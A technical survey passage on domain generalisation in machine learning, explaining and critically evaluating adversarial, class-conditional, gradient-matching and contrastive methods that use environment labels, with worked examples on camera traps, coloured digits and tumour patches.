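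### Training against an adversary

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced, can detect any difference that a second network can learn. This second network, the adversary, tries to predict the environment from the representation. If $L_y$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{env}}$ the adversary's loss, training looks for

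$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{a}\;\; L_y(\Phi,w) - \lambda\,L_{\text{env}}(\Phi,a)$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary's parameters. The adversary lowers its own loss, the classifier $w$ lowers the classification loss, and the representation $\Phi$ lowers the classification loss while raising the adversary's.

A gradient reversal layer between the representation and the adversary lets ordinary training code train the adversary to predict the environment and the representation to prevent that prediction. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the backward pass. Ganin and colleagues had two environments, so their adversary made a yes-or-no prediction. With $N$ environments, the adversary becomes an $N$-class classifier, as in *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019). If the environments supply equal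 numbers of examples, an adversary that can only guess has a loss of $\ln N$. An adversary may also fail because it is too small or undertrained, so it makes sense to check the finished representation by training a new adversary on it.

The motivation is a bound on the error in a test environment $T$, given a training environment $S$. Leaving out terms that shrink with more data, it is

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + d(S,T) + \beta$$

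Here $d(S,T)$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two environments apart, and $\beta$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both. DANN lowers the first two terms, but all three depend on the representation, and making the environments indistinguishable can increase $\beta$.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input $x$. In one environment, $x$ lies between $-1$ and $0$, and the label is 1 above $-0.5$. In the other, $x$ lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 only between $-0.5$ and 1.5 is perfect in both. If both ranges are shifted onto the interval from 0 to 1, the distributions match exactly, but the two environments now have opposite labels, so every classifier's two error rates add up to 1. Labels from both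 environments would expose this mistake in training, but it would go undetected at a new site.

### When class proportions differ

Matching fails even between labelled training environments if their class proportions differ. Suppose 90% of the photos at one site show deer, compared with 10% at another. If the representation has the same distribution at both sites, the model must predict deer on the same fraction $q$ of photos at each. A site's error rate is at least the gap between the true and predicted fractions, so

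$$R_1 \ge |0.9-q|, \qquad R_2 \ge |q-0.1|$$

$$R_1+R_2 \;\ge\; |0.9-q|+|q-0.1| \;\ge\; 0.8$$

With exact matching, the average error is at least 40%, even if deer are easy to recognise. Partial matching only partly solves this. If the model predicts deer on fractions $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the photos from the two sites, its error rates still add up to at least $0.8-|q_1-q_2|$. A perfect model would predict deer on 90% of the photos from one site and 10% from the other. DANN would penalise this model because an adversary could use its predictions to guess the site with 90% accuracy.

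Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For the deer example, their bound is only 0.27, so the direct argument is stronger. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) also concludes that better alignment means a worse joint error when label distributions differ.

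In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with three sets of digit images whose class frequencies differed, DANN's test accuracy rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although overtraining can lower accuracy for other reasons too.

Sampling the groups equally, as described earlier, removes this conflict only at sites that have both deer and other animals.

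### Matching within each class

The usual fix is to compare deer only with deer and foxes only with foxes. For CORAL, this means computing the penalty separately for each class and adding the results. For DANN, it means giving the adversary the label as an input, so that the features can't help it identify the site merely by revealing the species. A model that recognises deer perfectly is then no longer penalised because deer are more common at one site. The fix also works on Colored MNIST in principle. Among images with label 1, the mean of the colour code is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, while the mean of the shape code is 0.5 in both, so the penalty applies to colour but not to shape.

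Matching within classes can reject good representations, as the proof mentioned in the previous section shows. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that it can also accept a bad one. In a camera-trap version of the paper's example, an animal is an ocelot if its shape score $s$ is at least 0 and a fox otherwise. Each camera adds an offset $\alpha$ to the score, and the model's inputs are $x_1 = s+\alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. All scores are uniformly distributed over the ranges shown.

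| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset $\alpha$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $s$, ocelots | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $s$, foxes | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| $x_1$, ocelots | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1$, foxes | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, $x_1$ has the same distribution in both training environments, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In the test environment, this rule correctly classifies only a quarter of the ocelots, for an accuracy of 62.5%. Even the best threshold that fits the training data would reach only 75% there. The correct representation, $x_1-x_2=s$, allows perfect classification in every environment, but it fails the matching condition because the ocelots in environment 1 have higher scores than those in environment 2.

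The animals within a class differ, and the mix of animals changes from site to site. Mahajan and colleagues therefore match objects instead of classes, where an object is a set of images with the same causal features, such as photos of one animal from two cameras. Their loss adds a penalty on the distance between the representations of such pairs:

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\sum_{(j,k)} \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j),\Phi(x_k)\big)$$

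Two photos of one ocelot have the same $s$ but different $x_1$, so this penalty rejects $x_1$ and accepts $x_1-x_2$.

Few datasets record such pairs, so MatchDG constructs them. It starts with random pairs of images from the same class but different environments, and trains a representation with a contrastive loss, which pulls the members of each pair together. It periodically re-pairs each image with its nearest neighbour of the same class from another environment. Finally, it trains the classifier with the pair penalty. The method assumes that two images of one class always have more similar causal features than images of different classes, which is doubtful for a kitten and an adult ocelot.

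Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the pairs. Mahajan and colleagues trained on digits rotated by 30° and 45° and tested on digits at 0° and 90°. Accuracy was 59.7% with pooled training, 63.8% with random same-class pairs, 69.7% with MatchDG and 80.4% with the true pairs. On chest X-rays from three sources, MatchDG changed accuracy by $+3.1$, $-1.9$ and $-0.2$ points compared with pooling. Adding known pairs, made by altering copies of the same image, changed these differences to $+9.2$, $-0.3$ and $+4.2$. For camera traps, pasting one animal onto empty frames from two sites would make such pairs.

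Another advantage of pair matching is that it can still penalise a network that has memorised its training labels, whereas IRM's penalty disappears. This is because a network can label two images correctly without giving them the same representation. In the rotated-digit experiments, the distance between the representations of matched images stayed large even after pooled training had reached zero training error.

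### Matching gradients

Gradients show how each environment would change the model. Let $G_e$ be the gradient of the risk in environment $e$. A small step of size $\alpha$ that lowers the risk in environment 1 changes the risk in environment 2 by about $-\alpha\,G_1\cdot G_2$, so it helps both environments when the inner product is positive. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward large inner products by minimising, for $m$ environments,

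$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R_e \;-\; \gamma\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{e<e'} G_e\cdot G_{e'}$$

For the pooled colour rule on Colored MNIST, the gradients in A and B point in opposite directions, like the slopes in the IRMv1 calculation, so their inner product is negative. But agreement between gradients doesn't prove that a feature is invariant. When the weights on shape and colour are both zero, the gradients for shape are $-0.25$ in both environments and those for colour are $-0.40$ and $-0.30$, so colour contributes two thirds of the inner product.

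Differentiating the inner product requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Shi and colleagues' algorithm, Fish, avoids them. It copies the model, takes one gradient step on the copy for each environment in random order, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. With two environments, the second step starts from weights that the first step has already changed. Averaged over both orders, the copy moves by about

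$$-\alpha(G_1+G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2)$$

so it lowers the risks and raises the inner product. The second term is small when $\alpha$ is small. If the original moves all the way to the copy, Fish is just ordinary gradient descent with a separate batch from each environment in turn.

On a small linear task, Fish scored 93% in both training and test environments, while pooled training scored 97% in training environments and 57% in test environments. Fish's published score on the tumour patches from *WILDS* needs more caution because it used the length of pretraining that gave the best test accuracy, according to *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (Makino, Park and colleagues, 2025).

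Fishr compares the spread of gradients instead of their direction. As *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it, Fishr computes the variance of the per-example gradients in each environment and penalises differences between these variances. If $v_e$ is the vector of variances, one for each weight, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \|v_e-\bar v\|^2$$

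where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$. For a model with a single weight on a feature that is right with probability $p$, the variance works out as $p(1-p)$. Colour gives 0.09 in A and 0.16 in B, while shape gives 0.19 in both, so the penalty favours shape. Like V-REx, it also penalises differences that come only from a foggy site, and it loses its effect once the network has memorised the training data.

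### What each batch must contain

All these methods compare environments within a batch or a short series of batches. Ordinary shuffling is unsuitable because a batch of 128 photos from 200 sites would often contain only one photo from a site. Drawing a few sites first and then several photos from each works better, for example 16 photos from each of 8 sites.

Estimating covariances takes especially many examples. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ photos describes variation in at most $n-1$ directions, so 8 photos cover at most 7 directions of a representation that may have 2,048. For this reason, *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) develops a version of its covariance-based method that avoids estimating covariances. The estimates are also noisy. For many independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, two batches of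 $n$ photos from the same site have an average covariance penalty of about $1/(2(n-1))$, although the true difference is zero. The penalty is 0.07 with 8 photos per batch and 0.008 with 64. The network can reduce this noise by shrinking its features, but that does not improve its performance at a new site.

With hundreds of small environments, each batch compares only a tiny share of the possible pairs. A batch with 8 of 200 sites covers 28 of the 19,900 pairs. Running averages over many batches reduce the noise, but the averages for rarely drawn sites go out of date as the network changes. An adversary with 200 classes may memorise the few photos from small sites. Fish would need 200 steps for each update unless it used a sample of the sites.

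Matching within classes makes the shortage worse. With 100 species there are 20,000 combinations of site and species, and most of them probably have no examples. A practitioner can restrict the penalty to common species or merge similar sites, but merging assumes that the differences between the merged sites do not matter.

### Handling class proportions and appearance together

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, argue that a method must deal both with changes in class frequencies and with changes in how each class looks. They bound the risk in a held-out environment $i$ by the risk $R_{-i}$ in the other environments plus a term for each kind of change:

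$$R_i \le R_{-i} + \sum_c |\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c} + L\sum_c \pi_i(c)\,W(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, $R_{-i,c}$ is the risk on that class, $W$ is a distance between the distributions of that class's representations, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the representation. If deer go from 10% to 90% of photos and the risk is 0.05 for both deer and other animals, the frequency term is $0.8\times0.05+0.8\times0.05=0.08$. A change in class proportions therefore does little harm if the model is accurate on every class.

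The paper's method, RC-Align, holds out one training environment at a time. It takes a training step on the others, with a loss that pulls each example towards the average representation of its class in other environments. It then updates the original weights according to how well the adjusted model does on the held-out environment. A further theorem links the alignment loss to the distance $W$, but it adds the diameter of the whole feature space to the bound. Since $W$ can never exceed that diameter, the theorem would hold even if the alignment loss did nothing, so the evidence for the method is its measured results.

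On four standard image benchmarks, RC-Align averaged 73.0%, compared with 68.9% for pooled training and 72.6% for the best competing method. On the camera-trap benchmark, one of the four, it scored 52.6%, compared with 46.1% for pooled training and 52.1% for the same competing method. On five benchmarks with very uneven class frequencies, it beat pooled training by 1.3 to 8.6 points and the best competing method by 0.9 to 2.1. RC-Align took 45% longer to train than the pooled model.

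On the uneven camera-trap benchmark, DANN scored 68.7%, below pooled training's 75.3%, which is consistent with the argument about class proportions. But the class-conditional version of DANN reached only 70.3%, so unequal proportions cannot be DANN's only problem. It is also unclear how much of RC-Align's gain comes from handling proportions, because the only part of its loss aimed at them is the ordinary classification loss. On one benchmark, adding the alignment loss to pooled training raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. The held-out step brought it to 80.2%, and mixing the representations of different training examples brought it to 81.0%.

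## Contrastive training with environment labels

CORAL and DANN compare the representations of whole environments. A contrastive loss instead compares individual images, pulling the representations of some pairs together and pushing others apart. MatchDG uses such a loss to find matching photos, but the loss can also train the representation that the classifier uses. Environment labels can then help choose the pairs.

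### Positives, negatives and temperature

The loss takes one image at a time as the anchor. A positive is an image whose representation should end up close to the anchor's, and a negative is one whose representation should end up further away. Most methods measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It ranges from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for identical ones. For anchor $i$ with one positive $p$ and several negatives $n$, the loss is

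$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)+\sum_n \exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the scaled vector. The fraction acts like the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the loss concentrates on the negatives most similar to the anchor. If two negatives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the anchor, the loss pushes the first away $e^{0.6/\tau}$ times as hard as the second, which is 1.8 times at $\tau=1$ and about 400 times at $\tau=0.1$.

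Without class labels, the positive is an altered copy of the anchor, for example a cropped or blurred one, and every other image is a negative. This is self-supervised contrastive learning. The supervised contrastive loss treats all images of the anchor's class as positives. If $P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, it is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

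This loss gathers each class into a cluster, whereas ordinary classification loss only requires each image to lie on the right side of a boundary. Many methods compute $z$ with a small extra network on top of the representation and discard that network after training. Some then fit a classifier to the finished representation. Others add the contrastive loss to the classification loss and train the representation and classifier together.

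### A batch of four photos

Suppose a batch has one ocelot photo and one fox photo from each of two sites, and consider three representations. The first records only the species, the second only the site, and the third both equally. In the third, two photos have similarity 0 if they share only the species or only the site, and −1 if they share neither. The table gives the loss at $\tau=0.5$ when the anchor is the ocelot at site 1. By symmetry, the other three anchors have the same losses.

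| Positive | Negatives | Species only | Both | Site only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | The other three photos | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Ocelot at site 2 | Both foxes | 0.04 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Fox at site 1 | Both photos from site 2 | 4.04 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Altered copy | Fox at site 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Altered copy | Both photos from site 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Standard self-supervised training, in the first row, must distinguish all four photos, so it keeps both species and site. Using the other ocelot photo as the positive removes the site. The method in the fourth row also removes the site, without using species labels, because the site does not help distinguish two photos taken there. On real photos, this method would also keep anything else that varies within a site, such as the animal's pose or the time of day.

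None of these choices helps if the batch has two ocelots from site 1 and two foxes from site 2. The species-only and site-only representations are then identical, so every contrastive loss gives them the same value.

### Positives from other environments

Pairing images of the same class from different environments works when the unwanted feature differs between those environments, as the background did above, but it doesn't solve the original Colored MNIST. For two images with the same label, one from environment A and one from B, the colours match with probability $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. Their shapes indicate the same label with probability only $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. Pulling such pairs together therefore strengthens the model's use of colour more than its use of shape.

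Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, tested this kind of pairing on ordinary images. Their main experiments use OfficeHome, a benchmark with 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, once for each style. Adding a self-supervised contrastive loss to their starting method lowered average accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9%. They argue that cropping or recolouring an image rarely makes it look like one from another environment, so the loss may cluster each environment's images separately without constraining where the model places images from a new environment.

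Their method, DCCL, uses stronger colour changes and treats any image of the same class as a positive. Together, these raised accuracy to 71.8%. Wei and colleagues then varied where the positives came from.

| Positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same class, same environment | 70.4% |
| Same class, any environment | 71.8% |
| Same class, other environments only | 71.9% |

Links across environments matter here, since positives from the same environment gave no gain over the starting method. But using environment labels to select the links added only 0.1 points. Most of the labels' benefit came from balancing each batch equally across the three training environments, which meant that about two thirds of the same-class images already came from another environment.

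Some of these pairs may be too different to pull together. A pencil sketch of a guitar and a photo of one share few details, and forcing their representations to match may discard features that would help elsewhere. Another method, PCL, therefore compares each image with a learned centre for its class instead of with other images. It scored 71.6% on OfficeHome.

### Negatives from the same environment

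Environment labels can be more useful when class labels are scarce. A reserve may have thousands of photos without class labels but a record of which camera took each one. Lewis, Matton and colleagues (2026) train on such data in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*. They use altered copies of the anchor as positives and give more weight to negatives that seem to come from the anchor's environment.

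They train a second network to predict the environment from the representation. Unlike DANN's adversary, it does not send gradients back to the main network. Its predictions give the probability $w_{ij}$ that images $i$ and $j$ come from the same environment, and each negative then gets its own temperature:

$$\tau_{ij}=\max\Big(\tau_\alpha+\tau_\beta\big(\tfrac{1}{N}-w_{ij}\big),\ \tau_{\min}\Big)$$

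Here $N$ is the number of environments, $\tau_\alpha$ is the normal temperature, $\tau_\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\tau_{\min}$ prevents numerical problems. With two environments and both $\tau_\alpha$ and $\tau_\beta$ at 0.5, a negative with $w_{ij}=0.9$ gets a temperature of 0.3, and one with $w_{ij}=0.1$ gets 0.7. If both have a similarity of 0.6 to the anchor, the loss pushes the first away about seven times as hard as the second. If both have a similarity of −0.6, it pushes the first away slightly less hard, so the adjustment mainly affects negatives that are already similar to the anchor. Once the second network can no longer distinguish the environments, every $w_{ij}$ is $1/N$ and the loss reduces to the standard one.

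Lewis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 3s and 5s. The digits were red in one training environment, blue in the other and green in the test environment, with some random variation, and colour was unrelated to the digit. After pre-training, they fitted a linear classifier to the representation using 69 labelled images. The last column shows a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two training environments using the representation, where 50% is chance.

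| Pre-training | New environment | Training environments | Predicting the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive loss | 78.4% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| With a DANN adversary | 70.0% | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Same-environment negatives only | 72.8% | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| Adaptive temperature, better variant | 81.9% | 94.5% | 52.0% |
| Standard loss with random recolouring | 97.8% | 97.6% | 49.0% |

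Using only negatives from the same environment removed all environment information but lowered accuracy in the new environment. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network loses useful training signal when it never compares images across environments, which would explain why adjusting the weights of negatives works better than discarding them.

The last row shows that knowing what differs between environments helps much more. Randomly recolouring the copies makes colour useless for matching them and raises accuracy by 19 points, compared with 3.5 for adaptive temperature. An ecologist who knows that cameras differ in tint should therefore try recolouring first. Environment labels are more useful for differences that nobody can describe or imitate. The evidence so far comes from one simple task, which has two training environments and involves only covariate shift.

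### An explicit penalty on environment similarity

Makino and colleagues add a separate term that discourages the representation from grouping images by environment. Their method, supervised contrastive invariance learning (SCIL), trains two representations of each image, $z_c$ for the class and $z_s$ for the environment, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(z_c,y)+\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(z_s,e)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}(z_c,e)$$

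The first term is the supervised contrastive loss with images of the same class as positives. The second is the same loss but with images from the same environment as positives. The third is the penalty, weighted by $\alpha$.

The second representation, $z_s$, seems unnecessary. Separate networks produce $z_c$ and $z_s$, and no loss term connects them, so training one can affect the other only indirectly, for example through the choice of when to stop. When Makino and colleagues removed $z_s$, results on their version of Colored MNIST were similar. On tumour patches, $\alpha$ had the same effect without $z_s$, though results varied more between runs.

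To define the penalty, let $\ell_{ij}$ be the logarithm of the probability that anchor $i$ matches image $j$:

$$\ell_{ij}=\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_a\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

For each anchor, the penalty adds up these values over the other images from the same environment and over the images from different environments, and takes the absolute difference:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_i\Big|\sum_{j:\,e_j=e_i}\ell_{ij}-\sum_{j:\,e_j\neq e_i}\ell_{ij}\Big|$$

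With two equally common environments, the two groups are the same size, apart from the anchor. The denominator in $\ell_{ij}$ is the same for every $j$ and cancels. The penalty is then zero when the anchor is, on average, as similar to images from its own environment as to images from the other.

The representation can still depend on the environment when the average similarities are equal. Suppose the vectors from site 1 point east for ocelots and west for foxes, while those from site 2 point north for ocelots and south for foxes. Every anchor has an average similarity of about 0 to both sites, so the penalty is almost zero, but the direction of a vector identifies its site exactly. The first term of the objective would still pull the ocelot vectors from the two sites together.

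The penalty can also be high for a good representation. If deer appear in 90% of the photos at one site and 10% at the other, a perfect species code gives each deer photo from the first site an average similarity of 0.8 to photos from its own site and −0.8 to photos from the other. DANN has the same problem when class proportions differ between environments, and sampling classes equally at each site would avoid it here too.

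With three equally common environments, the penalty favours matches across environments instead of treating matches within and across environments equally. Two thirds of the images now come from other environments, so the second sum has about twice as many terms as the first. All the terms are negative, so the sums can be equal only if the average $\ell_{ij}$ within the anchor's environment is twice as far below zero, for example −12 compared with −6 for the other environments. At SCIL's temperature of 0.1, the anchor would then be more similar to images from other environments by 0.6 on average. Dividing each sum by the size of its group would remove this effect.

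It turns out that no representation can reach this target for every image. With three equally common environments, the average similarity within environments minus the average similarity across them is one sixth of

$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\|m_1-m_3\|^2+\|m_2-m_3\|^2$$

where $m_k$ is the mean vector of environment $k$. This cannot be negative, so images can't be more similar across environments than within them on average, apart from a tiny effect of leaving out the anchor. The penalty always stays above zero, and it comes close to its minimum when all images have the same vector. The first term of the objective has to prevent that, so a very large $\alpha$ is risky.

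### SCIL on coloured digits and tumour patches

Makino and colleagues tested SCIL on a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST. In one training environment, 0 is pure red and higher digits are paler red. In the other, the digits are green, and higher digits are a purer green. All test digits are white. Within each training environment, the shade identifies the digit exactly, but so does the shape, because the dataset has no flipped labels.

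This version suits SCIL's penalty because red and green reveal the environment. In the original Colored MNIST, colour alone does not, so a representation that uses only colour has the same average similarity within and across environments. The penalty would then be close to zero and would not discourage that representation.

The second dataset was Camelyon17, the *WILDS* collection of tumour patches described earlier, which come from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches, between 53,425 and 132,052 each, and another 33,560 patches for measuring in-distribution accuracy. A fourth supplies 34,904 patches for out-of-distribution validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test.

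The table gives average test accuracy, over ten runs for SCIL.

| Method | Ten-digit Colored MNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| SCIL, penalty weight 0 | 25.5% | 61.9% |
| SCIL, penalty weight 192 | 82.9% | 72.7% |
| Pooled training | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Group DRO | 35.0% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 37.0% | 66.3% |
| CORAL | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| DANN | 39.0% | 55.2% |
| Fish | 48.2% | 49.1% |

The two SCIL rows use the same network, batch size and amount of training, so comparing them shows the effect of the penalty. The penalty adds 11 points on Camelyon17 and 57 points on the digits, though the digit results have a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. Without the penalty, SCIL did worse than pooled training on both datasets, so part of each gain only makes up for that. On Camelyon17, SCIL with the penalty beat pooled training by 7 points.

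Even this advantage is uncertain, because Makino and colleagues chose the weight of 192 after looking at test results. As the weight rose, test accuracy rose but accuracy on validation data from the training environments fell. The other methods were tuned using that validation accuracy. Tuning SCIL the same way would set the weight to 0, and SCIL would then score 25.5% and 61.9%, below pooled training on both datasets.

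Most of the other Camelyon17 figures also come from the public *WILDS* leaderboard, where image sizes, networks and training budgets may differ. SCIL shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and used no pretrained weights. Makino and colleagues say that the table does not support a direct comparison between methods. It supports only the narrower finding that some value of the penalty weight would have helped at the test hospital.

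The penalty did not improve results on two other image benchmarks, PACS and VLCS. PACS has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and VLCS combines photos from four older collections. On both, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy in the new environment. Makino and colleagues therefore recommend SCIL only where the two accuracies move in opposite directions, and cite a study of 172 datasets in which they more often rose together. A practitioner can check how the two are related by training pooled models with many settings and plotting each model's accuracy on the training environments against its accuracy on a held-out environment. If the points slope upwards, the penalty is unlikely to help.

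SCIL has another use in biology, where researchers often want a representation free of environment effects more than a classifier for a new environment. Makino and colleagues trained it on 26 million images of cells with 5,050 kinds of genetic change, grown in 34 separate wells. SCIL's representation was better than hand-designed features and several other learned representations for identifying genes that work together, and less useful for predicting which well a cell came from. They tested well prediction only with a linear classifier, so the representation may still have contained information about the well that such a classifier couldn't use.

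### Removing too much

A penalty that removes environment information may also remove useful information. Makino and colleagues warn that hospitals differ in their patients as well as their stains, so removing information about the hospital can also remove medically relevant information.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, describe a related problem that they call over-invariance, where a model keeps some invariant features and drops others. Suppose the coat pattern and the body outline both identify an ocelot at every training site, so that either is enough. A model that keeps only the pattern loses nothing in training, but it fails at a new site where most photos are dark and only the outline is visible. Formally, a set of features $O$ is over-invariant if it is part of the full invariant set $Z$ and

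$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[y\mid O]=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[y\mid Z],\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{test}}[y\mid O]\neq\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[y\mid Z]$$

This definition does not involve a penalty, so pooled training could drop the outline too. Wang and colleagues argue that strong penalties make the problem more likely, because each additional feature may add variation between environments.

Their simulation gives only weak support for this. They trained networks with IRMv1 and V-REx on eight invariant features and found that the networks responded much more strongly to some than to others. But some features were more reliable than others, because all had means of ±10 while their standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 5, so a good classifier would also weight them differently.

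DivIL's remedy is to add a self-supervised contrastive loss to whatever penalty is in use:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{invariance}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

It also sets a fixed share of the contrastive vector to zero, which is meant to spread information over more of the representation. The contrastive loss trains the network to distinguish individual images, which discourages it from dropping details. As the four-photo example shows, these include details about the site as well as the species, so the invariance penalty must then remove the site information.

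On the original Colored MNIST, the gains were small. Adding DivIL raised test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% for IRM, from 67.1% to 67.5% for V-REx and from 69.2% to 69.3% for Fishr. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.8 and 1.5 points, and Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for the added loss. But Colored MNIST is not a demanding test of over-invariance, because shape is the only invariant feature deliberately built into it.

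The largest gain on text came from training GPT-2, a small language model, on one collection of sentence pairs and testing it on MultiNLI. Accuracy on one part of MultiNLI rose from 54.7% with pooled training to 59.2%, but on another part it rose only from 54.4% to 55.5%. These figures are for the best settings tried. Without the invariance loss, accuracy on the first part was still 57.1%, so about half of that gain came from a contrastive loss that uses neither class labels nor environment labels. Over-invariance remains a plausible concern, but these experiments do not show that it causes large drops in accuracy in practice.

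### Gains that do not come from the labels

Contrastive methods usually change several things at once, and some of the changes help without any environment labels. Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, added the ordinary supervised contrastive loss to pooled training on Camelyon17. The table gives accuracy at the two unseen hospitals.

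| Training | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 55.0% | 52.9% |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| With Kutsuna's modified loss | 80.2% | 63.4% |
| With strong weight decay | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| With strong random image changes | 72.7% | 66.9% |

The modified loss requires positives to be closer than negatives by a margin. Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared network weights, did about as well at the validation hospital, and random image changes did better at the test hospital. Accuracy at the test hospital varied by up to 9 points between runs of some of these methods, so their exact ranking is unreliable. But since general regularisation can raise accuracy by this much, an 11-point gain from an environment penalty does not prove that training needed the hospital labels. On camera-trap images from *WILDS*, Kutsuna found little difference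 between pooled training and either contrastive loss. He suggests that the many training sites may already have prevented the overfitting seen with three hospitals.

Batch size also matters. In a random batch of 32 images from 65 equally common classes, an anchor has on average only 0.5 other images of its class, so many anchors have no positive. With 2,048 images, the average is 31. SCIL used batches of 2,048, and its results on both Colored MNIST and Camelyon17 were generally better with larger batches. When memory is limited, a queue can store vectors from earlier batches for comparison; Kutsuna's held 65,536. Camera-trap data need a large batch or queue even more, because a rare species can form a cross-site pair only if the same comparison includes images of it from two sites.

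Pretraining probably explains most of DCCL's gain. DCCL pairs images across environments, but it also ties the new network's features to those of the original pretrained network. Half the time, the positive for an image is that same image's vector from the pretrained network. Another loss trains a small network to reconstruct the pretrained features from the new ones. On OfficeHome, these two parts alone raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%, and adding the cross-environment pairs raised it to 73.5%.

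Wei and colleagues explain this by measuring how easily a chain of close neighbours can link all images of a class, from both old and new environments. They find the smallest distance that connects the whole class, subtract the average distance between its images and divide by the standard deviation. Lower values mean better connections. On OfficeHome the value was 0.49 for the pretrained network and 2.85 after pooled training, so pooled training seems to break links that pretraining had made.

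A better pretrained network increased the benefit in some cases. DCCL beat PCL, which does not use the pretrained features in this way, by 1.9 points with a network pretrained on ImageNet and by 9.3 points with one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The features must come from the network that the new model starts from. When Wei and colleagues anchored a small ResNet to the features of a larger one, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.6%.

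Pretraining also matters a lot on Camelyon17. A pretrained ResNet-50 trained on pooled data reached 88.7% in Wei and colleagues' test, and DCCL reached 96.7%. Both are far above SCIL's 72.7%, although differences in the networks and image sizes may explain some of the gap.

One can test whether environment labels helped by training a second model with those labels shuffled among images of the same class, while keeping the pretrained weights, batch size, image augmentations and contrastive loss fixed. Any gain that remains after shuffling must come from something other than the environment labels. In both runs, each batch should still contain equal numbers of images from each true environment, unless the test is also meant to measure the effect of that balancing.

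## Giving the predictor information about its environment

IRM, DANN and SCIL all use environment labels to make a model ignore its environment. The opposite approach is to give the model the environment label, or at least some information about the environment. This suits posterior drift, where the best classifier differs between environments, so no predictor given only the photo can be optimal in all of them.

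### A photo and the other photos from its site

Domain generalisation began with this approach. Zhu and colleagues recount that Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott first formulated the problem in 2011 for flow cytometry, in which a machine measures individual cells and a classifier sorts them into types. Treating each patient as an environment, their predictor takes both the measurements $x$ of one cell and the distribution $P_e(x)$ of measurements from all of that patient's cells. An unlabelled sample from a new patient gives an estimate of this distribution.

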